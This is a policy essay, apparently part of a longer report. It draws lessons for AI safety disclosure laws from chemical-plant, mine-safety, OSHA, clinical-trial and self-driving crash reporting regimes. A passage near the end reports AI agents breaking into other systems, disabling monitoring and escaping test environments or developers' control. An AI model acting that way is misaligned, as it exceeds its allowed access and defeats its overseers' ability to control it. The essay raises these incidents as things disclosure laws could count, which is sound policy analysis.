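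Calling the summary an ingredient label does not settle the matter either, because an ingredient list can itself be a trade secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the federal appeals court in Boston struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish each cigarette brand's ingredients, holding that publication would take the manufacturers' trade secrets without compensation.

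SB 53's redaction clause answers most of this objection because it lets developers remove trade secrets from the documents they must publish. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" and notes that the state must also keep trade secrets out of its own public reports. A developer could still object if an official leaked a confidential submission. The clause does not answer the free-speech claim, because the First Amendment applies whether or not the information is valuable.

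The clause also lets developers hide embarrassing details by calling them trade secrets. Auditors who can read the unredacted documents, as Illinois will require, would discourage false claims of secrecy without making any real secret public.

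## Toxic release figures and worst-case accident plans at chemical plants

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to measure whether they prevent catastrophes, but American chemical plants have been subject to two disclosure laws for decades. The Toxics Release Inventory requires them to publish how many pounds of toxic material they release in ordinary operation, a harm that occurs every day. The Risk Management Program requires them to estimate how many people their worst possible accident could reach, although most plants will never have such an accident.

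### What plants report to the Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, 40 metric tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic chemical, leaked from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killing about 2,000 people and injuring 100,000. Soon afterwards, a pesticide release in West Virginia put 150 people in hospital. Lori Bennear, then Lori Snyder, describes both accidents in a draft paper in the US Environmental Protection Agency's workshop proceedings, *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004). Congress responded to the accidents in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which led the agency to create the Toxics Release Inventory.

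A plant must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees, and handles enough of a listed chemical in a year. The usual threshold is 25,000 pounds for a chemical the plant makes or processes and 10,000 pounds for one it uses in another way. The plant reports how many pounds of the chemical it released into air, water and land, injected underground or sent elsewhere. At first, the inventory covered only manufacturers and about 300 chemicals. EPA later added mines, power stations and other industries, and more than doubled the list of chemicals.

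Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, and EPA audits only a small number of reports each year. Reported releases fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995, and supporters of disclosure often cite this drop as proof that disclosure works.

### Share prices and later emissions

EPA published the first Toxics Release Inventory figures in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) tested whether investors learned anything new from the figures by measuring abnormal returns, the part of a share's price change that movements in the wider market do not explain. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day of publication. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies that had reported higher releases.

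A $4.1 million loss is only 0.4% of the value of a $1 billion company, but it suggests that investors had underestimated how much these companies polluted, or how much the pollution might cost them in fines, lawsuits and cleaner equipment.

*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day the toxic release figures were published later reduced their emissions more than other companies in the same industry. This is some of the best evidence that disclosure changed behavior, because it connects a company's response to the fall in its share price.

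The cuts may have other explanations. A company that shocked investors may have had an unusually bad first year, in which case its emissions might have fallen anyway. It may also have had more low-cost ways to cut pollution than its competitors. Regulators and neighbours also saw the figures, so their pressure could have produced some of the cuts.

Sanders finds that households also responded to the inventory, changing their beliefs about local pollution when EPA added new data. In a survey that Michael Kraft and colleagues cite in EPA's workshop proceedings, over half of the corporate leaders acknowledged that pressure from community activists had affected their companies' behavior. Kraft and colleagues studied 11,353 plants between 1991 and 1997 and found that states with more members of conservation groups had a higher ratio of plants cutting releases to plants increasing them. Those states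 may also have stricter regulators, which could explain part of the difference.

### Whether plants reported accurately

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations that EPA's pollution monitors measured. When plants reported large drops in emissions, the monitors did not always measure similar drops.

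Their other test used Benford's law, a pattern in the first digits of many large sets of numbers. About 30% of the numbers begin with 1, and the share declines with each digit until fewer than 5% begin with 9. De Marchi and Hamilton expected the plants' reports for a chemical to show this kind of decline if the monitors' readings did. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that plants were reporting inaccurate figures for two heavily regulated chemicals.

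Neither test proves that anyone lied, because monitors also pick up pollution from traffic and from plants too small to report, and crude estimates or rounding can disturb the pattern of digits. Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, found that the lead reports became more accurate over time. Still, a plant can report lower releases by changing how it estimates them, without changing its operations.

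### Reductions caused by the reporting threshold

Plants can also disappear from the inventory while they continue to pollute. Suppose a plant uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent a year and releases 2,000 pounds. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report, and the inventory's total falls by 2,000 pounds even though the plant's releases may have hardly changed.

*What do we really know?* (Bennear 2008) estimated the size of this error in Massachusetts. The state requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and its form has an optional question asking why a plant has stopped reporting a chemical. Plants stopped reporting a chemical in 3,758 cases between 1990 and 1999. According to the 2004 draft, they answered the question in about a third of these cases, and in two-thirds of those answers the plant said it still used the chemical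 but below the reporting threshold.

For plants that did not answer, Bennear predicted the reason from their industry, the year, their past releases and how close they had been to the threshold. In the draft, Bennear then recalculated the state's releases under three assumptions about what plants did after they dropped below the threshold.

| Assumption about plants that dropped below the threshold | Fall in releases at plants' own sites, 1990–1999 |
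|---|---|
| They released none of the chemical | 75.7% |
| They reduced releases at the average rate of plants still reporting | 68.2% |
| They released the same amount every year | 43.1% |

People who add up the inventory's figures implicitly make the first assumption. If the last assumption is correct, about 40% of the apparent improvement never happened. The middle assumption is more plausible and implies an error of only about a tenth. When Bennear counted only the plants that had said they were below the threshold, the maximum error was about 17% for on-site releases between 1991 and 1999.

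The reporting threshold distorts comparisons between plants more seriously. Bennear divided plants into four groups by how much they released and found that up to 45% could be in the wrong group. The "cleanest" group was the least reliable, because it could include plants that used several chemicals in amounts just below the threshold. AI laws that rely on compute thresholds similarly miss models that fall just below them.

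### How much of the fall disclosure caused

Even on Bennear's most pessimistic assumption, on-site releases in Massachusetts fell by 43%, so plants did become cleaner. It is much harder to say why, because in the same years regulators introduced new rules, technology improved and some industries shrank. In a survey from the early 1990s that Kraft and colleagues also cite, the two most common reasons plants gave for reducing releases were compliance with regulation and their employees' health.

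Researchers also lack a good comparison, because the country had no similar record of toxic releases before the inventory began and the manufacturers it covered all started reporting at about the same time. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui questions the common belief that disclosure caused the fall, noting that the existing evidence consisted mainly of share-price studies. In *Information as a Policy Instrument in Protecting the Environment*, however, Cohen (2001) credits the inventory with a "significant voluntary decrease" beyond what other laws required.

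If Bennear's maximum error of 40% of the reported fall applied to the whole country, the national fall of 45% would represent a real fall of 27%. Disclosure would be only one cause of that fall, along with regulation, technology and changes in the economy. If disclosure caused half of it, it reduced releases by about 14%, which would be a worthwhile result for a cheap policy, but no study establishes the true share. Disclosure probably caused some of the fall, because investors reacted to the figures and the companies they punished most made larger cuts. The evidence does not justify crediting it with most of the 45%.

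A fall in pounds released can also be misleading, because a pound of one chemical may be far more dangerous than a pound of another. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared what states did with the inventory's data. Health risks fell significantly where states processed the data, but hardly changed where states only spread the figures more widely, even though plants there released fewer pounds. This supports the argument that disclosures do little good until experts interpret them.

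### What a risk management plan contains

The Risk Management Program deals with accidents. Congress ordered it in the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, and EPA issued the main rule in 1996. A plant has to register if it holds more than a set quantity of a listed chemical. For hydrogen fluoride, which is lethal at 30 parts per million in air, that quantity is 1,000 pounds. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to relax the program, counts 11,510 registered plants in 2023, including refineries, food factories and warehouses.

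Each plant must calculate a worst-case scenario in which its largest container of a chemical fails. For a toxic gas, the plant assumes that everything inside escapes within ten minutes, in calm weather that keeps the gas concentrated near the ground. The plant then works out how far the gas would remain dangerous and how many people live within that distance. The distance is six miles or less in 90% of toxic worst-case scenarios.

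The worst-case scenario describes how bad an accident could be but not how likely it is. Two plants with identical tanks would report the same scenario even if one maintained its tanks well and the other let them rust. The plan's other main parts give some idea of this difference.

The accident history lists a plant's serious accidents over the previous five years. The prevention plan describes how the plant keeps its chemicals contained. Plants in the strictest of the program's three categories must analyse what could go wrong, review any equipment change for safety, check new equipment before starting it, and control welding and other work that could cause a fire. They must also have an emergency plan.

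Unlike the Toxics Release Inventory, the program requires plants to take precautions as well as describe them. California's SB 53 similarly requires large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it specifies what a framework must include in much less detail than EPA does for a prevention plan.

### The 1999 law and the reading rooms

The first plans were due in 1999. Officials feared that terrorists would search thousands of worst-case scenarios online for the plant whose destruction could harm the most people, so Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act that year to restrict access to the scenarios. In April 2000 the Justice Department supported the restriction in a report on the risks of posting them online. The department found that gathering scattered information in one place could help criminals choose a target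 even if each piece was already public.

Congress restricted access to the scenarios, but anyone can read paper copies in a federal reading room, for up to ten plants a year anywhere in the country. Visitors can also read the scenarios for every plant that could endanger the emergency-planning district where they live or work. However, EPA acknowledges that even large states have few reading rooms, generally far from the communities at risk.

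The law restricted only the scenarios and the analysis behind them, for security reasons. But EPA also kept the rest of its database, including the accident histories, off the internet for years. People who wanted this information had to visit a reading room, find a state or local official with access, or file a freedom of information request.

### Changes to public access since 2017

EPA has repeatedly changed how easily people can get the unrestricted information.

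| Year | What EPA did |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Required plants to give information about their chemical hazards to anyone who asked, within 45 days |
| 2019 | Repealed that duty on security grounds, but kept a requirement for a public meeting after a serious accident |
| 2024 | Restored the duty for people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles, and put most of its database online without the worst-case scenarios |
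| 2026 | Proposed to repeal the duty again and keep the website, but remove its map and limit searches to a county or a plant's name |

Plants would not have had to comply with the 2024 duty until May 2027, so it may never take effect. In August 2026 the law firm Spencer Fane wrote that it expected a final rule later that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026).

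The website gives residents something valuable they did not have before 2024. But the proposal would also end a plant's duty to tell neighbours about certain safety recommendations it has rejected, the kind of information a company is least likely to volunteer. EPA estimates that ending the duties to provide information would save plants $12.7 million a year. That is about $1,100 for each registered plant, so cost is a weak reason for the change.

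### Whether publication helps attackers

EPA's view of the security risk from disclosure has changed with each administration. In 2019 it decided the previous rule had given too little weight to terrorism. In 2024 it cited two studies that found no link between the availability of information and deliberate attacks, and said nobody had attacked the industries now in the program since the 1970s. In its 2026 proposal, EPA stresses security again but also notes that it publishes facility and chemical data in the Toxics Release Inventory without any increase in security risks.

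The lack of attacks does not show whether terrorists would have used a searchable national list of worst-case scenarios, because EPA never published one. The Toxics Release Inventory is an imperfect comparison because it lists a plant's releases over a year, not the number of people a single accident there could kill.

The objection is therefore strong against a national list that would let an attacker rank plants by potential deaths, but much weaker against publishing accident histories. Residents can learn from a list of past leaks that a plant may be careless, but the list is of little use to a terrorist, who would care more about the size of the plant's tanks. Restrictions can also burden residents more than attackers. A terrorist planning for months may be willing to travel to a reading room, while a parent who wants to know about the plant near a school may give up.

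A similar division would work for AI. It is much safer to publish whether a company ran a test, who approved the release and whether an incident occurred than to publish the technical details that SB 53's redaction clause and the European Union's confidential reports protect. EPA's experience suggests that officials and companies might withhold much more than those details, so a law should specify what they must publish as well as what they can withhold.

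### The effect on accidents

Nobody has shown how much the Risk Management Program's disclosures reduce accidents. EPA reports that accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, while the number of registered plants fell from 12,396 to 11,510. The accident rate per plant fell by about 41%. EPA gives the same two accident figures for all plants and for only those in the strictest category, so it has probably mislabeled the figures in at least one place.

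Access to the worst-case scenarios was restricted in the same way for the whole period, so a change in access cannot explain the fall. Researchers also cannot easily separate the effects of disclosure from those of the required precautions.

By contrast, *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that accidental releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50% in recent years. Both figures could be right, since they may cover different years and kinds of accident. The total number of reportable accidents could also have fallen while the number of the worst ones rose.

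Disclosure could still save lives by helping people prepare. In 2024, EPA cited a study that found well-informed communities were better prepared for accidents. But Fung, Graham and Weil argue that disclosure cannot work if nobody acts on it, and this benefit depends on local emergency planning committees, which are supposed to turn information about chemicals into evacuation plans. In a 2023 survey, states counted 2,554 active committees and about 1,236 that were inactive or of unknown status.

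### Why rare accidents are hard to learn from

It can be hard to measure whether a safety rule prevents accidents. New Jersey requires some plants to consider safer technology, and in 2019 EPA compared the state's accident rate with the national one and concluded that such rules probably did not work. In 2022 EPA decided that the comparison could not support any conclusion. The relevant industries in New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year.

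Suppose a state has an average of one accident a year, and a new law halves the risk. Over ten years the state should expect five accidents instead of ten. But even if the law did nothing, there would be a 7% chance of five or fewer, so a decade of data might not show whether the law worked.

It is much harder to measure whether a law prevents disasters. Suppose a catastrophe happens on average once in 50 years, and a law reduces that to once in 100. The chance of getting through 20 years without one would be 67% before the law and 82% after it. Twenty years without a catastrophe would therefore be only slight evidence that the law works, and a catastrophe in the second year would not prove that it had failed.

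Past losses can also make prevention look like poor value. EPA's 2026 proposal would repeal a 2024 requirement that certain refineries and chemical makers adopt safer technology or other safeguards. The requirement would cost about $169 million a year, and accidents at these plants caused an average of $278 million a year in measured damage between 2014 and 2023. EPA concludes that the safeguards would have to prevent at least 60% of the damage to be worth the money, and says it knows of no evidence that they would.

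This calculation leaves out disasters that did not happen in those ten years. A disaster that costs $50 billion and happens once a century adds $500 million a year to the average damage, but any given ten-year period has a 90% chance of not including it. Regulators who wait for accident statistics to justify a precaution may therefore not act until after the disaster.

Supporters of a law still need some evidence for it. They can check whether plants comply, whether neighbours and emergency services use the information, and whether plants fix the faults they find. Passing these checks doesn't prove that a law prevents disasters, but a law that fails all of them is unlikely to prevent any.

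### Chemical stocks and AI models

AI poses both kinds of harm that these two laws address. A catastrophe would be rare and may never happen, but incidents in which agents break into other systems or escape their developers' control are already common enough to count. California's attorney general alleges more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI alone.

A worst-case scenario is easier to write for a chemical plant than for an AI model. An inspector can check how many pounds of gas a tank holds, and chemists know how much of it is lethal. All plants also use the same assumptions about the weather, so their figures can be compared. An AI model has no such quantity to measure. Its abilities depend on its tools, its safeguards and the person using it, and a test may miss an ability that a determined user later finds. Two AI companies could therefore reach very different conclusions about the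 same model, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was right.

The Toxics Release Inventory had an effect because investors, journalists and neighbours could compare its figures, even though the figures were flawed. AI laws could produce more comparable figures by requiring developers to publish how often their agents enter outside systems without permission, disable monitoring or escape a test environment, and how much the developers use those agents. Legislators would have to define each event tightly and check the counts, or companies could improve their figures in the same ways some chemical plants did.

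## Mine safety records and workplace penalties made public

The strongest evidence that publicity can make companies safer comes from two studies of American workplaces. Both compared sites exposed to new publicity with similar sites that were not, whereas researchers studying the Toxics Release Inventory had no good comparison group. In both cases, though, government inspectors had already found the violations.

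### Section 1503 of the Dodd-Frank Act

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller of West Virginia responded by adding a clause on mine safety, section 1503, to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed that year mainly to reform the financial industry.

Section 1503 applies to mine owners that file financial reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their regular reports must list the serious safety violations, proposed penalties, legal disputes and deaths at each American mine, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure*. They must also file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector orders miners out of an area because of imminent danger.

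This information was already public, because the federal mine safety agency had posted each mine's violations and injuries online since 2000. The agency inspects surface mines at least twice a year and underground mines at least four times.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines owned by listed companies with other mines between 2002 and 2013. Suppose serious injuries fell from 100 to 80 a year at the listed companies' mines and from 100 to 92 at the others. Injuries at the listed companies' mines would probably have fallen to 92 anyway, because of better equipment and other changes that affected every mine. The further fall from 92 to 80, or 13%, is the estimated effect of section 1503.

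The estimate for injuries was also 13%, counting only those that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week. Violations per hour of inspection fell by 11% relative to other mines. But coal mines with listed owners also produced 7.1% less coal per hour of work, which raised labor costs by about 0.9% of revenue.

A rough estimate of that price is $1.9 million per serious injury prevented. Mines owned by listed companies averaged 1.45 serious injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, so a 13% fall prevents about one a year for every 530 workers. On Christensen and colleagues' assumptions about coal prices and output, 530 workers produce coal worth about $212 million a year, and 0.9% of that is $1.9 million. The estimate combines coal mines' costs with injuries at all kinds of mine. Whether $1.9 million is good value depends on how many of the prevented injuries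 would have been fatal.

### Why repeating public information could matter

Few investors would have found the records on the agency's website. Berkshire Hathaway, for example, partly owned a Wyoming coal mine through three layers of subsidiaries, but the website listed the mine under its operator. Section 1503 made each owner gather the records of all its mines into one document that analysts and journalists already read. Senior managers also had to certify that document, which made it harder for them to claim they didn't know about a mine's problems.

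Investors seem to have reacted more strongly to imminent danger orders after the law took effect. Before then, the orders appeared only on the agency's website, and owners' share prices didn't clearly change in the five days after one. Once owners also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.70% relative to the market. Mutual funds also cut their holdings by more after such orders than they had before the law.

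The share-price result is only weakly significant, and about three-quarters of the companies never had to file such a notice. If pressure from investors made mines safer, most owners must have been responding to the threat of a bad reaction. Embarrassment among managers could explain the results equally well, and Christensen and colleagues could not measure how much it mattered.

### Other explanations for the safer mines

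If inspectors became more lenient once serious violations had to appear in a company's financial reports, that would not explain why injuries fell, or why minor violations, which owners did not have to disclose, fell as well.

Public anger after Upper Big Branch is a more plausible alternative explanation, since it may have put more pressure on listed companies than on private ones. Christensen and colleagues looked for a similar difference after the 2006 Sago mine disaster, which led to a safety law covering all mines, and found none. This result is reassuring but not conclusive, because in 2010 Congress singled out listed owners, who may have feared that stricter rules would follow.

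The study also found no sign that listed companies were selling more of their most dangerous mines to private owners, though the companies became slightly more likely to close those mines.

Mine owners complained that the disclosure rule was unfair. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that companies must disclose every citation, even though the mine safety agency later reduces or withdraws many of them. The SEC had proposed requiring some extra context but decided the burden would probably outweigh the benefit.

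### Press releases about dangerous workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates most other American workplaces and inspects fewer than 1% of them a year, according to the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Matthew Johnson on Regulation by Shaming*. In 2009 its head, David Michaels, tried to increase the effect of each inspection by having OSHA send local newspapers and trade publications a press release naming the employer whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. Two regions already did this.

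Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with $41,000 in penalties is probably no more dangerous than one with $39,000, but is much more likely to appear in the newspaper. OSHA did not announce the cutoff, so employers could not try to stay just below it. Johnson examined later inspections of other nearby workplaces in the same industry, where managers and workers were most likely to have seen the news.

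Johnson's online appendix gives the main calculation. Within five kilometers of a workplace just above the cutoff, inspectors later found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection than around a workplace just below it. But OSHA followed its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. Dividing 0.40 by 0.24 shows that a press release reduced violations by about 1.7 per inspection, or 73% of the average of 2.3.

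| Distance from the publicized workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Within 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Within 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Within 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from about 19% to more than 100%. The evidence that press releases had some effect is stronger. Johnson's 2017 draft repeated the test with false cutoffs and found no effect. Before 2009, the $40,000 cutoff made a difference only in the two regions that already used it. Workplaces in other industries did not improve, even nearby ones.

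The draft also found that inspections prompted by deaths or other very serious accidents were about half as common around workplaces just above the cutoff as around those just below it. Such accidents were rare, so this estimate is also uncertain.

### Whether one press release is worth 210 inspections

Johnson concluded that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) reports how he reached this number. In the three years after a typical press release, OSHA inspected about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 50 kilometers and found 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had found that inspecting a workplace reduces its later violations by 48%. With these rounded figures, multiplying 311 by 30 and dividing by 48 gives about 194, which is close to the published 210.

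Given the margin of error on the 30%, one press release could match the effect of anywhere from about 50 to 340 inspections. Even 50 would be a large effect for a press release. But the calculation leaves out any effect an inspection has on neighboring workplaces. OSHA also could not replace inspections with press releases, because every press release depended on an inspector finding serious violations.

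### Why employers responded

Employers may have improved because they feared how their workers would react. Press releases reduced violations at other workplaces within ten kilometers by about 1.8 per inspection where unions were strong, but had no measurable effect where unions were weak. Employers also reduced violations of all kinds, including kinds the press release had not mentioned, so they were probably doing more than guessing what inspectors would look for next.

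*The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) is close to a replication. It uses the same cutoff to study 554 press releases issued between 2003 and 2023. Workers' complaints to OSHA rose by about 15% at workplaces in the same county and industry, and the increase lasted about six months. The increase came mainly after press releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower program, in states with strong unions, and when news outlets covered the story.

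This supports Johnson's view that workers make publicity effective, but it does not confirm the 73% figure. Heese and Leonelli found that inspections prompted by complaints rose by 14% and violations by 21%, whereas Johnson found fewer violations per inspection. Both results could be right, because a complaint tells an inspector where to look. Heese and Leonelli also report fewer injuries, but the size of the effect is unclear because they give the reduction as 0.48% in their calculation, while their total of 144 injuries prevented requires 48%.

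### Objections to the press releases

Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety for anyone to credit a press release. Johnson largely avoids this problem by comparing workplaces on either side of the cutoff, where those other influences should be much the same. Foulke also doubted that the effect would last, but Johnson still found fewer violations in the third year. Foulke's better point is that an employer with 100 minor violations and a small penalty would get no press release.

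An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the policy may work but argues that it is unlawful because OSHA punished employers before any hearing and without authority from Congress. In one press release, OSHA accused a company of "blatant disregard" for the rules, and a court later dismissed every charge. The article recommends that press releases state the allegations neutrally. Neutral wording would be fairer, but Johnson's study cannot show whether it would deter other employers as much.

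OSHA later cut back sharply, from a few dozen press releases a month to four or five, Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter.

### What frontier AI lacks

Frontier AI has no equivalent of the mine inspector. An OSHA inspector who finds a missing guardrail can cite a rule that requires one, but even the auditors in Illinois will only check whether developers keep their own promises. Mine owners also had to publish violations counted by the government, whereas AI developers mostly report on themselves. Neither study shows that this kind of self-reporting improves safety.

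AI also lacks frequent injuries that researchers can count. Christensen and colleagues compared injuries at more than 10,000 mines, and Johnson's main estimate uses nearly 10,000 inspections. Researchers could count smaller AI incidents, but only a few companies build frontier models, and the same laws cover nearly all the large developers. That leaves few similar companies outside those laws for comparison. Strong evidence about AI disclosure may therefore never exist, even if disclosure works.

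Finding an audience for the disclosures is less of a problem. Journalists and rivals follow the leading developers closely. A skilled researcher who loses confidence in one company can often move to another, which gives staff some of the leverage that unions give factory workers. But factory workers demand safety partly to protect themselves, whereas most of the people an AI catastrophe would harm do not work for the developer. Investors may also matter less. Christensen and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to private companies, which have no share price that bad news could affect.

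### What AI laws could borrow

The mine study suggests that where information appears and who has to sign it both matter. A state could require a developer's chief executive to certify each year whether the company had followed its safety framework, and to list every breach in a standard format. This would cost little if the company already kept proper records, and would make it harder for the chief executive to deny knowing about a breach.

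The OSHA study is a reason to name companies. California's yearly reports on critical safety incidents will be anonymous, so they cannot embarrass a particular developer or help its staff and investors respond. The state could instead issue a press release whenever it penalizes a developer under SB 53, with instructions for reporting similar problems elsewhere. If the state waited until a court had imposed the penalty, it would also avoid the Cato Institute's objection to punishment before a hearing.

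Publicity might deter a large AI developer more than SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Johnson reports that the chief executive of a big company once told Michaels that OSHA's fines did not matter, but the prospect of a press release did.

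## Enforcement of reporting on clinical trials and self-driving cars

Like AI developers, drug companies and self-driving car companies mostly report on themselves. The United States requires both to report but has enforced the two requirements very differently. Sponsors of clinical trials routinely fail to post results, and the regulator lists no fines. But four authorities took action against the robotaxi company Cruise after it left one fact out of its account of a crash.

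### The duty to post trial results

Suppose a company tests a useless drug in ten trials, and two look favorable by luck. If it publishes only those two, doctors will think the drug works. Registration makes this harder, because researchers must enter each trial in a public database, ClinicalTrials.gov, and state the main outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Anyone can then see that a trial exists, even if its results never appear.

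A 2007 federal law, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, extended compulsory registration to most trials of the drugs and medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates, apart from small early ones. It also requires sponsors to post results within a year of collecting the last data on the main outcome. The duty to post results effectively applied only to trials due to report after January 2018, according to *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a public tracker run by the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at the University of Oxford. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* notes that a federal court extended the duty in February 2020 to trials from 2007 to 2017.

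### How many sponsors comply

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 trials (41%) or, counting late submissions, for 2,686 (64%). They concluded that compliance was poor and not improving, which probably reflected a lack of enforcement.

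DeVito estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines that it had not levied, according to The Transmitter's *Sponsors of clinical trials may report data late or never*. The estimate is a theoretical maximum. Most of it consists of daily fines, which can begin only after the FDA formally notifies a sponsor and gives it 30 days to comply.

The latest official figure, which FDA announced in April 2026, is that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to the duty had no results in the database. This is slightly better than the 36% in DeVito and colleagues' study, but the two figures may not be comparable because, as King & Spalding's *FDA reminds sponsors and researchers to disclose clinical trial results to ClinicalTrials.gov* points out, FDA did not disclose which years it had examined. FDA also did not say how many of the other trials' results had arrived late.

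On 30 March 2026 FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. Formal enforcement has been much rarer. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. Even if all eight had concerned those 3,000 trials, fewer than three trials in a thousand would have drawn one. FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* showed no fines against the eight recipients as of July 2026. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

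Sponsors that violate clinical trial reporting rules can face serious penalties, but FDA warns them before it considers a fine. The law firm McDermott's *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data* lists a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, a public notice and the loss of federal grants. Daily fines of up to $10,000 can follow. FDA sends a preliminary notice, then a formal one, and then allows 30 days to comply. A sponsor that wants to hide a bad result for as long as possible can wait for the formal notice, post the result within 30 days and probably pay nothing.

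One reasonable defense of FDA's leniency is that patients benefit from reported trial results, not from fines. Two of the eight formal notices went to individual doctors, for whom a fine of $10,000 a day would be ruinous. The agency's list shows a response letter in six of the eight cases, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. But if notices usually get an answer, FDA could achieve a lot by sending more. When the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned for tougher enforcement, FDA agreed to publish its preliminary notices but refused to impose the fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

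Publicity has not made up for the lack of fines. The Oxford group's tracker has publicly listed sponsors with overdue trials since at least January 2020, and almost 30% of trials still lacked results six years later.

Still, most sponsors eventually report without being fined, so a weakly enforced duty may be better than none. The study of thirty British universities found that about 90% of their completed trials in the American database had no results there as of October 2020. The American law covered only four of those trials. The 90% is only roughly comparable with DeVito and colleagues' 36%, because British universities have less reason to use an American database and may have published their results elsewhere.

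### Heart trials before and after registration

Registration may have changed what researchers reported, as well as whether they reported it. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency.

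| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Treatment helped | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Treatment did harm | 1 | 1 |

Researchers who have not committed to a main outcome can measure several and emphasize whichever looks best. If a drug does not reduce deaths, they can report that it lowered blood pressure. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without registration, the researchers might have presented those trials as successes, and the later success rate might have looked much like the earlier one.

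Kaplan and Irvin also tested other explanations for why fewer later trials showed a benefit. Comparing new drugs with effective older ones would have made a benefit harder to show, but the share of trials that used a placebo hardly changed, at 60% before 2000 and 64% after. Companies had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have made positive results more common.

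This before-and-after comparison covers a small number of trials, and Kaplan and Irvin say it cannot prove that registration caused the change. Ordinary heart care improved over the same period, which left new treatments less room to help. The institute also became more involved in designing the trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials in many fields, or 28%, significantly favored the treatment. Compared with that rate, the 57% before registration looks suspiciously high, though the 8% afterward is also low.

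Another reason for doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list were first funded before 2000, the year the database opened. Researchers must have registered these trials partway through. Registration could still have stopped them from switching outcomes at the end, but it cannot explain how they originally designed the trials.

FDA's fines had little to do with whatever registration achieved here. The institute adopted registration early, and soon after 2001 many leading journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials. All 25 later trials were registered, whereas 41% of sponsors' results reached the database on time. Registering a trial takes far less work than posting its results, but researchers who need a grant or a publication also have an immediate reason to obey the funders and journals that can refuse them.

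Before testing a model, AI developers could make a similar commitment by publishing which tests they will run and what score would count as dangerous. SB 53 lets them set vaguer thresholds.

### The order to report self-driving crashes

In June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. It used an existing power to demand information, so it did not need a new law. It sent the order to 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021).

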